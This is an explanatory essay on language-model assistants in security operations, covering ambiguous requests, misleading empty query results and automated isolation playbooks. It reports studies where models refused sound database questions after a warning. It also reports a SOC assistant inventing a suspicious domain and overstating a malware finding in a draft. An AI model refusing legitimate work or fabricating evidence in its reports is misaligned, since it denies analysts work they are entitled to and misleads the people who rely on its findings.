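Only LAPTOP-2 appears in every row. Choosing among three periods and deciding whether to include failed attempts, incoming connections and the scanner gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 readings, and each selects a different set of machines in this dataset. Isolating MAIL-1 would stop the company's email, but leaving it connected could be worse if the 3:30 a.m. connection was the attacker getting in.

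### From an address to a machine

These records all include the machine's name, but many other records do not. A firewall typically records only addresses, so its entry for LAPTOP-2 might show that 10.0.4.23 contacted 203.0.113.7 on Friday at 14:40. DHCP usually assigns an internal address like 10.0.4.23 to a computer for a limited time, and by Wednesday the address may belong to LAPTOP-9. A system that looks up the current holder will then isolate the wrong machine and leave LAPTOP-2 online, even though it interpreted the request correctly and found the right address. To identify LAPTOP-2, the system needs the DHCP record that covers Friday at 14:40, and the clocks of the firewall and the DHCP server have to agree.

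Machines also share addresses. All the computers in a branch office may reach the internet through one router, so a firewall further along records a single address for fifty people. Only the router's records, if it keeps them, can show which computer made the connection. The address they connect to may also be shared, since a hosting company can run hundreds of websites on one server, so a laptop that contacted that address may have visited a harmless site.

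Names are not much safer. A laptop that the IT department wipes and reinstalls may keep its old name but appear in the security tool as a new device with a new identifier. A tool call that finds its target by name could then pick the laptop's old entry.

Asking the analyst does not solve this problem, because the analyst knows what "the machines" meant but not which computer had the address 10.0.4.23 on Friday afternoon. The system has to look that up in the address records. If the company did not keep them, the system cannot answer the request for that connection and should report which record is missing instead of choosing the most likely computer.

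### When a question is worth its cost

For requests that a question could settle, the system has to weigh the question against a guess. Let p be the chance that the likeliest reading is right, L the cost of acting on a wrong one and c the cost of a question. Acting at once has an expected cost of (1 − p) × L. If the answer settles the matter, asking costs c. The system should therefore ask when

```
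(1 − p) × L > c
```

Suppose the system's reading is right with probability p = 0.8, and a question takes the analyst c = 1 minute. If the request is only a search, and a wrong reading means L = 3 minutes to notice the mistake and search again, guessing takes 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 minutes on average. That is less than a minute, so the system should guess. If the request is to isolate machines, and a mistake means L = 120 minutes of lost work and repairs, guessing takes 0.2 × 120 = 24 minutes on average, so the system should ask. Guessing and asking take the same average time when p = 1 − c/L, which is about 67% for the search and 99.2% for the isolation.

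The rule is a simple case of the value of information in decision theory, which *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces to Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the general form to language models. The model lists what the user might want and assigns each possibility a probability. It then estimates how good its best action would be now and how good it would be after a question, averaged over the possible answers. The difference is the value of the question, and the model asks it if that value exceeds the penalty for asking. If a right action has no penalty, a wrong one has a penalty of L and the answer removes all doubt, the value is (1 − p) × L.

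The condition that the answer removes all doubt matters for the running request because it has four open choices. If the most likely reading of each is right 90% of the time, independently of the others, all four are right only 66% of the time (0.9⁴). A question that settles one of them raises this to 73%. For a search, that saves an average of about 0.2 minutes (0.07 × 3), so the question is not worth asking. For an isolation, it saves almost nine minutes.

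Dong and colleagues tested their method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping. They varied the penalty for asking a question and the stakes, with a correct diagnosis worth ten times as much as a correctly guessed animal. In 18 of 20 conditions, the method did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternative. None of the tasks resembled security work, but the results show that a model can adjust its questions to the stakes when a procedure makes it do the calculation.

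### What models do with an open request

Without such a procedure, models mostly guess. Xu and colleagues built 204 tests, each with three versions of a database request. One version leaves a calculation choice open, such as whether to count rows or distinct items, and the other two each specify one reading. They gave the tests to four current models and told them to state any important assumption and supply SQL for other readings.

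The models answered 80–98% of the specific requests correctly. When a request was ambiguous, they returned both readings much less often. Among tests where the same model had answered both specific versions correctly, Claude Sonnet 5.5 returned both readings 58% of the time, GPT-6 Sol 48%, Claude Haiku 4.5 31% and GPT-6 Luna 15%. The models mentioned the ambiguity in 38–70% of all tests. Most of the failures were silent guesses rather than plain model errors. In 72–94% of the tests where a model left out a reading, it could write the correct query when asked for that reading directly.

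Warnings help less than one might expect. *PremiseSQL* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 1,800 questions and a deliberately flawed version of each, under three sets of instructions. The flaws included ambiguity, contradictions and requests for data not in the database. When a question was flawed, the model was supposed to point out the flaw and write no SQL.

| Instruction | Detected the flaw | Wrote SQL for the original question |
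|---|---|---|
| Write SQL for this question | 32% | 99% |
| The question may contain errors | 67% | 90% |
| The question is flawed | 93% | 52% |

The 93% is not impressive, because the models had been told the answer. When they were told the same about sound questions, they often agreed and declined to write a query. The largest Qwen3.5 model wrote SQL for fewer than 1% of the sound questions. Some of the original questions may really have been ambiguous, but far too few to explain a drop to 52%. Xu and colleagues found that about one in ten questions in BIRD, one of the two collections Lin and colleagues used, has a different answer under another reasonable reading.

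Under the milder warning, the models averaged 67%, but they detected 97% of the questions that contradicted themselves and only 24% of the ambiguous ones. That difference matters in a SOC. A contradiction is visible in the text, but an ambiguous request looks normal until someone thinks of the second reading.

More context can make a model less likely to ask. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten older models general-knowledge questions, 575 of them ambiguous. Most models recognised a majority of the ambiguous questions when told to judge whether they were ambiguous, but when told to answer them, they asked for clarification at most about 5% of the time. Adding relevant encyclopedia passages made them ask even less often. Li, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, saw a similar effect in a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8. It asked fewer questions and got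 fewer answers right when it received the whole database at the start instead of exploring it step by step. A security assistant that receives the open incident and the conversation so far may likewise settle on a plausible answer too quickly.

### What questions achieve

When models do ask, their results improve a great deal. Li and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 171 database tasks with an average of 3.6 ambiguities each, using a second copy of the model to play the user. The model answered 22.8% of the tasks correctly without asking questions. When it was free to ask, it asked an average of 2.3 questions and got 74.3% right. An ordinary user would probably see a smaller gain, because Li and colleagues kept only tasks that the model could solve once it had every clarification.

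More than half of those correct answers, 40.4% of all tasks, left at least one ambiguity unsettled, so the model had guessed right. The correctness scores described earlier don't measure this. Models often stop asking questions too early. In *BIRD-INTERACT* (2025), an earlier test with about four ambiguities per task, the systems asked for clarification about once per task, and unresolved ambiguity caused more than 80% of the errors. Even when Li and colleagues told the model to plan its questions first, it planned 4.1 on average and asked 3.3. They then kept the planned questions in a list outside the model and refused its SQL until it had asked or deliberately dropped each one. Wrong answers with an unsettled ambiguity fell to 8.2% of tasks, from 17.0% when the model could ask as it liked.

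An assistant may still write the wrong query after the user gives a useful answer. Sullutrone and colleagues tested eight open models, which could usually tell that a question had a problem but often misjudged which kind. The models also often wrote the wrong SQL even after a simulated user had cleared up the problem. One cause may be that many assistants rewrite the request and the reply as a single new question. Xu and colleagues compared this with leaving the request unchanged and adding the user's choice as an extra clause. Adding the clause produced correct SQL 80.7% of the time, 8.5 to 10.5 percentage points more often than rewriting. The rewritten question usually kept the user's choice but lost another detail, which in the running example could be the address or the restriction to last week.

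### Models do not know p

The rule needs a probability. Dong and colleagues have the model state its own probabilities, but there is little reason to trust them. Su and Cardie found that models asked to judge ambiguity also label many clear questions as ambiguous.

Another approach is to have the model write the query several times and treat agreement as confidence, but a model can make the same guess each time. Xu and colleagues drew five queries from each model on 55 of their tests, and no model's five queries included both readings in more than 14 tests. In the remaining tests, at least 41 for each model, agreement would have suggested that there was nothing to ask. In a similar method, Li and colleagues had the model write a second query and return to asking questions if the two disagreed. The model neither asked more questions nor found more ambiguities than before.

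For isolation, a poor estimate of p does little harm. The threshold for acting without asking is 99.2%, and no realistic estimate comes near it when a request doesn't specify the period and direction. A designer can therefore have the system ask before every isolation whose targets depend on an unspecified detail, regardless of the model's confidence.

Searches are harder to judge, mainly because L is uncertain. The figure of three minutes assumes that the analyst notices the wrong reading. Suppose that one misreading in ten goes unnoticed and leads to 120 minutes of extra work. Then L is 3 + 0.1 × 120 = 15 minutes, guessing loses an average of 0.2 × 15 = 3 minutes, and asking is worthwhile even for a search. A quicker remedy is to print the reading above the results, for example "past seven days, successful outgoing connections, scanner included". Analysts who read this line would notice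 more mistakes, which would bring L back towards three minutes. The line would usually be accurate, since Xu and colleagues found that when a model stated its reading, the statement matched its SQL in at least 99% of responses.

### Too many questions

The other objection is that people type requests to save time, and an assistant that keeps asking what they mean wastes it. Under the rule, this objection holds for searches but not for isolations. With the original figures, an analyst who runs 40 searches a day would lose 40 minutes to answering a question about each, but only 24 if the assistant guessed. For two isolations a day, the questions would take two minutes, while guessing would lose the analyst 48.

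A question may also take more than a minute of the user's time. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* cites experiments showing that badly timed interruptions take time to recover from. Additional questions also become less useful. When Li and colleagues made Claude Opus 4.8 ask about ten questions per task, accuracy rose to 88.9%, but nearly half of the questions were unimportant or ones the user could not answer.

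An organisation can avoid some questions by deciding once that, for example, "last week" means the past seven days, and having the interface display that default. This works only for choices that somebody foresaw. For the rest, *AmbiSQL* (2025) describes a system that offers the possible readings as multiple-choice options, which are quicker to answer than an open question. Among commercial database assistants, according to Xu and colleagues, Snowflake's rejects a question it classifies as ambiguous and suggests alternatives, while Databricks' asks for clarification where the customer has instructed it to. For Copilot in Defender, Microsoft warns that ambiguous prompts may produce less relevant output and that a generated query may not reflect the analyst's intent, so the analyst has to notice any mismatch.

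For searches, a tool can run the likely readings and show all the results instead of asking or guessing. Xu and colleagues had the model first decide whether a request was open to more than one reading and then answer each reading separately. Claude Sonnet 5.5 returned both readings for 78 of 111 open requests, and its answers to specific requests stayed about as accurate. Users replied 35 to 41 fewer times per 100 requests than when the model asked first.

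For the request in the running example, the system could show two lists in this way, one for the past seven days and one for the calendar week. The analyst would see at once that whether LAPTOP-1 and LAPTOP-3 are included depends on the choice. The system can't isolate the machines on both lists to be safe, so someone still has to pick one. The reduction in replies was also measured with a simulated user that always recognised the reading it had in mind, whereas a hurried analyst may take the first list.

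## Why an empty result can mislead

An empty result doesn't show the analyst that the request has more than one reading, as two lists side by side would. If the example request finds no machine that connected to 203.0.113.7 last week, the analyst has nothing to isolate and a good reason to close the alert.

### Loud and silent failures

A query can fail loudly, by stopping with an error message, or silently, by running and returning nothing or too little. A loud failure usually takes a minute or two to fix, because the model can use the message to correct the query or the analyst can rephrase the request. A silent failure gives neither the model nor the analyst a reason to try again.

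Measures that reduce error messages can let a faulty query run and return wrong results without warning. The Query Refiner in NL2KQL does this when it replaces an invented column with the wrong real one. Muzammil and colleagues tried a prompt that told the model to ignore any part of a request that mentioned a field missing from the schema. If an analyst asked for the finance department's laptops and the table had no department column, a model following that prompt would return everyone's laptops, and nothing would show that it had dropped a condition.

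They rejected this prompt because it scored worse than a simpler one, but the simpler one can also mislead a model. It gives `Timestamp < ago(7d)` as a pattern for time conditions, and that expression selects records *older* than seven days. A query for the past seven days needs `>` instead of `<`. If a model copied the pattern for the running request, the query would return only LAPTOP-1 of the seven machines in the earlier example, because it connected nine days before the analyst asked. The query would miss LAPTOP-2, LAPTOP-3, LAPTOP-5 and the scanner. One laptop is a more believable answer than none, so the analyst might well isolate it and consider the job done.

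### What "no results" can mean

An empty table looks the same whatever the reason for it:

| Reason | In the running request | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | No machine connected to the address | Ruling out the other reasons |
| Wrong column | The query looks for 203.0.113.7 in LocalIP | The conditions in the query |
| Wrong period | The query ends on Sunday, and the connection was on Tuesday | The exact start and end times |
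| Missing data source | Only the firewall recorded the connection, and the query reads only Defender's table | The list of sources searched |
| Expired record | The analyst asks about March, but the system deletes records after 90 days | The date of the oldest record |
| No permission | The analyst's account cannot read the Paris office's records | The list of sources the account cannot read |

A schema check would pass the query in every row of this table. Even a lack of permission causes no error, because NL2KQL hides the tables that the user may not read. The model then writes a query for the remaining tables, and that query runs normally.

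Data can also be missing without the SOC knowing. After the breach at the credit-reporting company Equifax, the US Government Accountability Office found that a device for inspecting network traffic had let encrypted traffic through uninspected. According to SecurityWeek, this happened because a digital certificate had expired ten months before the breach. The attackers ran commands and stole data over an encrypted connection while the certificate was expired, so even a well-written query of the device's findings could not have revealed this activity.

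Microsoft had gaps in its security logs after a bug, starting at about 23:00 UTC on 2 September 2024, stopped some of its monitoring agents from uploading data properly. Help Net Security's *Microsoft lost some customers’ cloud security logs* put the loss at several weeks. Sentinel was among the affected products, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Microsoft described the data as partially incomplete. A partial loss is harder to notice than a total one because most searches still return something.

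### How much reassurance an empty result gives

Muzammil and colleagues describe the harm from wrong queries as asymmetric. A filter on the wrong column returns no rows and lets a real threat go undetected, while an over-broad query adds to alert fatigue, the loss of attention that comes from seeing too many alerts. If the model leaves out the time condition and returns 400 machines, the analyst can see that something is off and narrow the search, but a query that is too narrow can end the investigation. This asymmetry applies when a person reads the results, since an over-broad query is far more dangerous if a tool isolates every machine the query returns.

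Probability shows how far an empty result should lower an analyst's suspicion. Suppose that an alert has a 20% chance of being a real intrusion, and that the query finds the intrusion only if it is faithful. If f is the share of queries that are faithful, then by Bayes' rule:

```
P(intrusion | empty) = 0.2 × (1 − f) / (0.2 × (1 − f) + 0.8)
```

Out of 1,000 such alerts, 200 are intrusions and 800 are not:

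| | 60% of queries faithful | 95% of queries faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusions found | 120 | 190 |
| Intrusions missed (empty result) | 80 | 10 |
| No intrusion (empty result) | 800 | 800 |
| Chance of an intrusion after an empty result | 80/880 = 9.1% | 10/810 = 1.2% |

An empty result lowers the chance of an intrusion from 20% to 1.2% with the more reliable translator, but only to 9.1% with the less reliable one.

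The 60% and 95% are assumptions, not row scores such as NL2KQL's 0.534 or schema-validity scores. None of the KQL translation tests described earlier measures the share of faithful queries.

The calculation also assumes that every unfaithful query returns nothing, that harmless activity never matches the query, and that the model translates requests about real intrusions as well as it translates others. The first assumption is somewhat pessimistic, because a query with the wrong dates may still catch one of several compromised machines. It is more doubtful that a faithful query always finds the intrusion, because the records have to exist. If the telemetry covers only 90% of intrusions, queries from the 95% translator find 171 of the 200 and miss 29, and the chance of an intrusion after an empty result is 3.5% instead of 1.2%. With a perfect translator, it would still be 2.4%. Once translation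 is good, gaps in the data can matter more than errors in the query.

Asking the same model for a second query may not help much. If its errors were independent, and each query had a 60% chance of finding an intrusion, two empty results would leave a 3.8% chance that there was one. But Xu and colleagues found that, with ambiguous requests, a model tends to make the same guess each time. If the second query always repeats the first one's mistake, the chance stays at 9.1%, the same as after one empty result. The analyst is likely to learn more by searching a different source, such as the firewall's records.

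Whether to keep looking after an empty result depends on how long checking takes and how much harm a missed intrusion would do. Suppose a further check takes half an hour and always finds what the query missed. At 60%, one in eleven empty results hides an intrusion, so the SOC spends 5.5 hours of checking for each one it finds. At 95%, it spends 40.5 hours. A missed intrusion can easily cost more than a week's work, but checking all 810 empty results would take 405 hours, which few SOCs have. A quick way to tell a thorough search from a poor one would let analysts limit these checks to the doubtful results.

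### Experts also search in the wrong place

Analysts who write their own KQL make these mistakes too, so translation is not to blame for every misleading empty result. No one appears to have published a measurement of how often experienced analysts' own security queries miss what they were meant to find. The closest is the comparison of Sieve with quick handwritten scripts, but Luo and colleagues wrote those scripts themselves.

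In September 2023, an attacker got into the customer support system of Okta, a company that manages logins for other businesses. Bradbury (2023), Okta's chief security officer, explains in *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System* why the company found no suspicious downloads in its logs during 14 days of active investigation. When someone opens a file attached to a support case, the system logs one type of event, but when someone goes straight to the Files tab, as the attacker did, it logs a different type with a different record ID. The investigators had searched for access to support cases and then examined the logs linked to those cases, so they missed the attacker's downloads.

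On 13 October, BeyondTrust, a customer that had reported suspicious activity, gave Okta the attacker's IP address. Investigators used it to find events they had not seen before and traced them to a compromised account, which they disabled on 17 October.

On 18 October they noticed that the logs they had searched lacked the final hours of the attacker's access, because some records had arrived late. They ran the same query on the updated logs and found more stolen files. The next day they identified Cloudflare as the fifth company whose Okta sessions the attacker had targeted.

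Okta had reported that the attacker accessed files associated with 134 customers, fewer than 1% of the total. In November, its staff recreated a report that the attacker had downloaded. According to Okta's *October Customer Support Security Incident*, they noticed that the file logged in the attack was larger than the one they had generated in their first investigation. They had left the report template's filters on, while the attacker had run the report without filters. The unfiltered report listed the names and email addresses of everyone who used the support system.

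This case shows that a specialist team can search for two weeks and miss evidence that its own systems had recorded, although one case can't show how often experts make such mistakes. A clue from outside, a second run after late records arrived, and a file size to compare with all helped. A person who writes a query by hand has to choose the event type and may later question that choice, but an analyst who types a sentence may not know that there was a choice.

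### The written answer is a second translation

Many analysts will read a summary of the results before the results themselves. Microsoft recommends its Threat Hunting Agent for "getting direct answers", among other uses. If a query returns no rows, a model could write "No devices connected to 203.0.113.7 last week." That sentence covers every device in the company, but the empty result shows only that no row the query could read met its conditions. A model can make this mistake even when the query matches the analyst's request.

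In *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google, tested how well language models summarise security incidents in experiments with 18 security analysts and 50 real incidents. These summaries are the last step of an investigation and report its findings to stakeholders, auditors and legal experts. When the models worked alone, 35% of their summaries omitted critical details and 42% contained factual inaccuracies. A summary can have both faults, so between 42% and 77% had at least one.

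When analysts and models wrote the summaries together, the analysts needed less effort and the summaries became more readable and consistent, but a readable summary can still be inaccurate. The error rates probably overstate the problem for a two-line answer from a current model, since summarising an entire incident is harder and the study dates from August 2025. Omissions are still a particular danger with an empty result, because the model may leave out the detail that explains why the result is empty.

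Summaries also reach people who never see the query. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), a study of SOC practitioners, participants said language models already help them draft summaries for executives. An executive who reads that the company found no sign of an intrusion cannot tell whether the search included the firewall.

In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Al Faisal and colleagues (2026) built a language-model agent that searched logs and drafted reports on alerts in daily use at a large university's SOC. They examined 108 tickets (the SOC's records of individual alerts) that six analysts had put through the agent. For 12 of these tickets, the agent's tools returned nothing even though the information existed, and the analysts had to fill in the device, the user or the content of the traffic by hand.

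In the same tickets, the assistant made two invalid tool calls, and both failed visibly. One passed an internet address to a tool that accepts only domain names. An error on another ticket was harder to notice: the assistant invented a suspicious domain that appeared neither in the alert nor in any tool's output. The invented domain fitted the pattern of domain names that the alert was about, and the analyst discovered the error only by asking where the domain had come from.

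In another draft, the assistant reported a malware sample as though it had been found on a particular computer. The sample appeared in the alert only as background. The search had correctly found no matching process records on that computer, and the assistant noted this in the same draft. The 108 tickets cannot be used to estimate how often such errors occur, because the analysts chose which tickets to use and had seen the assistant's reasoning before reaching their own verdicts.

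### What to show beside "nothing found"

An interface can help analysts judge an empty result by showing the query, the sources it searched, the period it covered and anything it could not search. For the running request, that could look like this:

```
This search found no matching connections.

Looked for:    company devices that connected to 203.0.113.7
Period:        18 Nov 10:00 to 25 Nov 10:00, New York time
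Searched:      DeviceNetworkEvents, 1,240 devices
Data received: up to 25 Nov 09:40
Not searched:  firewall logs (no permission)
               38 devices without a sensor
Query:         [show KQL]
```

The first line describes the search and makes no claim about the network. The plain-language description is for analysts who have not learned KQL, many of whom would not notice LocalIP in place of RemoteIP. They would be more likely to notice the mistake in the phrase "company devices whose own address was 203.0.113.7". The line showing when data last arrived would help an analyst see the need to run the search again later, as Okta's investigators had to.

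Ordinary software should fill in these lines from the query and the system's records, because a language model could omit or invent details in them, as it can in its summaries. Software can read the period and the tables directly from the query, but it can list the 38 devices without a sensor only if the organisation has an inventory that includes them. It would have detected the uninspected traffic at Equifax only if something had been monitoring the inspection device. Partial losses such as Microsoft's in 2024 are also difficult to detect, because the software would have to compare the number of records with the usual number for that period, much as Okta's staff compared file sizes.

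Banstola and colleagues found that analysts want to see evidence of this kind. Their interface showed every tool call and the raw response, but analysts used the assistant on only three tickets in the first four weeks. The researchers then added screenshots of the pages the assistant had consulted, and use rose sharply. Analysts kept at least some of the screenshots in their final reports on 90% of the 105 later tickets. The researchers do not treat this as a controlled comparison. A screenshot of an empty result also proves only that the search took place, not that it was a search for the right thing. Running the query on an event known to exist would be a better test.

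Warnings on the screen may also disappear before anyone else reads them. On 26 of the 108 tickets, analysts deleted the uncertainty expressed in the assistant's draft. They often had good reason, since they knew things about the university's network that the assistant did not. But if an analyst deletes "firewall logs not searched", the next reader sees only that the search found nothing. To prevent this, the tool could automatically attach a list of unsearched sources to the closed ticket, separate from the text that the analyst edits.

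## When a mistranslated request becomes an action

If an analyst types "Isolate the machines that connected to 203.0.113.7 last week" into an interface that can act as well as search, a translation error can take a healthy mail server offline and leave a compromised laptop connected. In an interface that can only search, the same error could produce a misleading answer but would not disconnect the server.

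Elastic's *From Alert Fatigue to Agentic Response* describes an interface where an analyst types "Isolate the host involved in the BlackCat alert" (BlackCat is ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay). The agent uses the investigation to identify the host as host123 and displays its plan to isolate it. A stored workflow then sends the command. Elastic uses a fixed workflow for this last step so that the model cannot invent a command. This is sensible, but the agent has already chosen the machine by then. If it chose wrongly, the workflow will isolate the wrong machine and accurately log the action.

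### How far an action reaches and how long it takes to undo

The harm from a wrong action depends on how many people and systems it affects and for how long. Products differ, so the entries below are typical rather than exact.

| Action | What it reaches | How to undo it | What is lost meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate a computer | One machine and everyone who relies on it | One command, if the machine is switched on | One person's work, or a whole service if the machine is a server |
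| Disable an account | One person or program, in every system where it signs in | One command, and usually a new sign-in | Email and files, or the backups that a program's account runs |
| Block an address | Every machine behind the block | Remove the entry, once someone has found it | Any harmless sites at the same address |
| Delete email | One mailbox or all of them | Restore the messages, if the mail system kept copies | Messages that people needed |
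| Change a firewall rule | All traffic that the rule matches | Restore the old rule, if someone saved it | Possibly several services at once |

Isolation is easy to reverse because the device keeps its connection to the security tool, which can send the command to release it. A firewall change may be harder to reverse, because the new rule can cut off the administrator who needs to correct it.

Noticing a mistaken action often takes longer than running the command that reverses it. As with queries, some mistakes are obvious and others are silent, and the silent ones last longer. The owner of an isolated laptop will probably call the help desk within minutes. A blocked address may go unnoticed until the end of the month, when the accounts department tries to reach a supplier's website. If a tool deletes an email, the recipient may never learn that it arrived.

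Reversing an action also does not always reverse its effects. An isolated payment server can be back on the network seconds after its release, but the payments that failed during the isolation still need attention.

How much an action affects depends on its settings as well as its type. Palo Alto Networks' *What's New in Cortex (May '26)* (2026) describes single-click actions that delete emails or block senders globally. If an attacker forges a supplier's address in a phishing email, an analyst who types "block the sender" may want to stop the attacker, but a global block on the forged address would also stop the supplier's real invoices.

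### The Defender rule that deleted shortcuts

Automated security software was already causing this kind of harm before analysts could give it typed requests. On 13 January 2023, some Microsoft customers received a Defender update that made a protective rule misfire. The rule was meant to stop macros, small programs inside Office documents, from calling certain Windows functions. *Recovering from Attack Surface Reduction rule shortcut deletions* (Woodgate, 2023), a post on Microsoft's blog, explains that the rule produced false alarms and deleted the files that matched its faulty logic. Most of these were Windows shortcuts. People lost icons from their desktops, taskbars and Start menus, according to Directions on Microsoft (2023), which analyses Microsoft's products.

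Microsoft released a corrected update the next day, which prevented further deletions but did not restore the shortcuts that the faulty rule had automatically deleted. The damage was mild because deleting a shortcut doesn't remove the program it points to. Microsoft also wrote a recovery script, but users still had to recreate many of the shortcuts by hand.

Microsoft reported no impact on customers who did not have the rule in block mode. It had earlier advised switching to audit mode, in which a rule records what it would have blocked without blocking it. A customer who had tried the update in audit mode first could have seen the false alarms without losing anything.

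### Why a mistake in a playbook is worse

The Defender rule deleted shortcuts on so many computers because it was stored and ran automatically. Playbooks are also stored and run automatically, and a language model can now write them. Microsoft introduced its Sentinel playbook generator as a preview in February 2026. *Automate Your SOC* (Bertram, 2026), a tutorial based on Microsoft's documentation, reports that the generator became generally available in May.

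In "plan mode", the user describes the automation in ordinary language and answers the generator's clarifying questions, and the generator proposes a plan. Once the user approves the plan, "act mode" produces a Python program, documentation and a flow diagram. An administrator stores the web address and credentials of each external system in an "integration profile". A playbook can then reach any service that has a profile, such as a ticketing system or another company's security tool.

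*Introducing the next generation of SOC automation*, Microsoft's announcement (ShiranShuster, 2026), suggests a first prompt for the generator. The prompt is a request for a playbook that takes the user's sign-in name from an alert and checks whether the account exists in Entra ID, Microsoft's directory of accounts. If it does, the playbook disables the account, creates a ticket and notifies the security team. The playbook checks only that the account exists and relies entirely on the alert for evidence that it is compromised, so every false alarm that starts the playbook and names a real account could lock out an innocent employee.

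The prompt is also written as if the alert names only one user. An alert about a phishing email might name both the recipient and the colleague whom the attacker impersonated. According to Practical 365, a site for Microsoft administrators, alerts and incidents can contain several addresses and devices. Sentinel's traditional playbooks can also start from a single device, address or account, but only when an analyst runs them by hand.

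When an analyst types a command, a mistake happens once, and the analyst is usually there to see its effect. A mistake in a playbook recurs with every matching alert, including at night. Suppose a model gets 95% of requests right and a SOC needs the same action 100 times a month. If analysts type the request each time and the errors are independent, about five actions will be wrong. If the model instead writes one playbook, the average is still five, but there is a 5% chance that all 100 actions will be wrong and a 95% chance that none will be.

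The playbook also has the advantage that a team can review it once, without time pressure, instead of checking 100 commands during attacks. Microsoft relies on this review. The generator cannot run a new playbook by itself, and the playbook stays inactive until an authorised user enables it. Microsoft advises teams to read the code line by line and perhaps to start with a version that only logs its actions.

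But this review may be difficult. According to Bertram, the generator does not validate its code automatically, a playbook can have up to 5,000 lines, and an organisation can have up to 100 generated playbooks. Microsoft also presents the generator as a way for more of the team to contribute to automation, some of whom probably do not read Python well. They can read the documentation and the flow diagram, but these may repeat a misunderstanding in the code. For example, if the model took "the user" to mean the recipient of a phishing email, the code, documentation and diagram could all refer to the recipient, and a reviewer would have to notice that this was the wrong person.

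Users can also test a playbook on an alert before enabling it, but one test can easily miss a mistake that affects only some alerts. If a playbook mishandles one matching alert in 20, a test on one randomly chosen alert has a 95% chance of missing the mistake, and tests on 20 such alerts have a 36% chance of missing it (0.95²⁰). It takes about 60 tests to bring that chance below 5%. If 40 alerts a day start the playbook, the same mistake will cause about two wrong actions a day.

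Once a playbook is active, the rule that starts it can cover alerts from Sentinel, Defender and other connected tools across the whole organisation. Bertram notes that these rules cannot have an expiry date, so a playbook written during one attack may still be disabling accounts a year later, after people have forgotten why. He recommends starting with playbooks that only gather information or send notifications. His own sample prompt ends with an instruction not to disable the account automatically.

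The number of playbooks is also likely to grow. In *RSAC 2026*, a post on Microsoft's forum, Marcel_Graewer (2026) writes that most teams he has seen build a few obvious playbooks, such as one to isolate a host, and then stop because more would take too much work. He welcomes the generator for removing that obstacle but asks how teams will test the code, track versions and find the cause when a playbook fails at 2 a.m. A playbook that disables the wrong account is even harder to diagnose, because the software reports no error.

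### Five steps, each right 95% of the time

A single request can also involve several chances to go wrong. For the running request, the system has to fix the period, choose the table, filter on the right column, match the records to devices and call the isolation tool with the right identifiers. If each of these five steps is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is

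```
0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.774
```

or about 77%. An agent that investigates before it acts may take many more steps, and then even small error rates matter:

| Each step right | All of 5 steps right | All of 10 steps right |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% |

Errors at different steps are often connected. If the model takes "the machines" to mean only those in the open incident, it may filter the records by that incident and then isolate the devices on that same wrong list. If each of the five steps is right 95% of the time, all five would be right 95% of the time if their errors always occurred together, and 75% of the time if no two errors ever coincided. The 77% figure is therefore close to the worst case.

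When errors in different steps are connected, more requests come out entirely right, but the remaining failures are harder to catch. If only one step is wrong, its output may conflict with the next step, for example because a device identifier does not exist. But steps that all follow from one misreading are consistent with each other, so the plan the analyst sees looks coherent.

Systems can also recover from errors. If the agent corrects half of its mistakes at each step, all five steps are right 88% of the time (0.975⁵). But it is less likely to correct mistakes that produce no error message, such as a valid identifier for the wrong machine.

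### Attackers move while approval waits

A failure rate anywhere near 23% seems a clear reason to have a person approve each isolation. The argument against this is that attackers keep working while approval is pending. CrowdStrike (2026), which sells endpoint protection and response services, measures their speed as "breakout time", the time between an attacker's first access and their move to another system. For criminal attacks in 2025, the average was 29 minutes and the fastest took 27 seconds. CrowdStrike also says that attackers were 65% faster than in 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes that year. SecurityBrief US's *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (2026) reports that in another intrusion, attackers began stealing data within four minutes of first access.

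These figures come from CrowdStrike, which benefits when customers believe they need to respond quickly. But the time available for approval is even shorter than the figures, because they are measured from the attacker's first access rather than from the alert. If the alert comes ten minutes after first access, an average attacker moves to another system 19 minutes later. A five-minute approval would then usually be in time, but waiting until Monday morning would be too late.

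*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) simulated the tradeoff between fast response and human review. It applied several response policies to a language model's verdicts on 73 attack cases from a two-day run. Under one policy, a person reviewed every alert, with delays typical of working hours. Under another, the system immediately isolated the affected machine or account if the model called the alert malicious with a confidence of at least 0.8. It closed alerts the model called benign and sent the rest to a person.

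| | Person reviews every alert | Automatic response |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks contained, of 73 | 32 | 17 |
| Median time to containment | 28.7 minutes | 8.9 minutes |
| Reviews per day | 76 | 6 |

The automatic policy was about three times as fast and saved the analysts 70 reviews a day, but it contained about half as many attacks, partly because the model closed alerts about real attacks and nobody looked at them again. The two medians also come from different sets of attacks, and the 17 that the automatic policy contained may have been easier to recognise.

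These results are a better argument against closing alerts automatically than against isolating machines automatically. A SOC could let the system isolate machines when the evidence is strong and still have people review every other alert. It would lose most of the savings in analysts' time but keep much of the speed.

### When to act at once

Whether to wait for approval before containing a machine depends on how likely the machine is to be compromised and how much harm each mistake would do. The chance that it is compromised is p, the harm of containing an uncompromised machine is H, and the damage avoided by not waiting is D. For simplicity, we assume that the approver always decides correctly, although people often do not.

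If the system acts at once, it does harm only when the machine is innocent, so the expected harm is (1 − p) × H. If it waits, it loses D when the machine is compromised, so the expected loss is p × D. Acting at once is better when

```
p × D > (1 − p) × H
p × (H + D) > H
p > H / (H + D)
```

Suppose H and D are measured in hours of lost work and D = 9. If an innocent employee loses the use of a laptop for an hour, H = 1 and the threshold is 1/10, or 0.10. If 50 people lose the use of a central server for an hour, H = 50 and the threshold is 50/59, or 0.85. The system should therefore isolate the laptop even if the employee is probably innocent, but it needs strong evidence before isolating the server.

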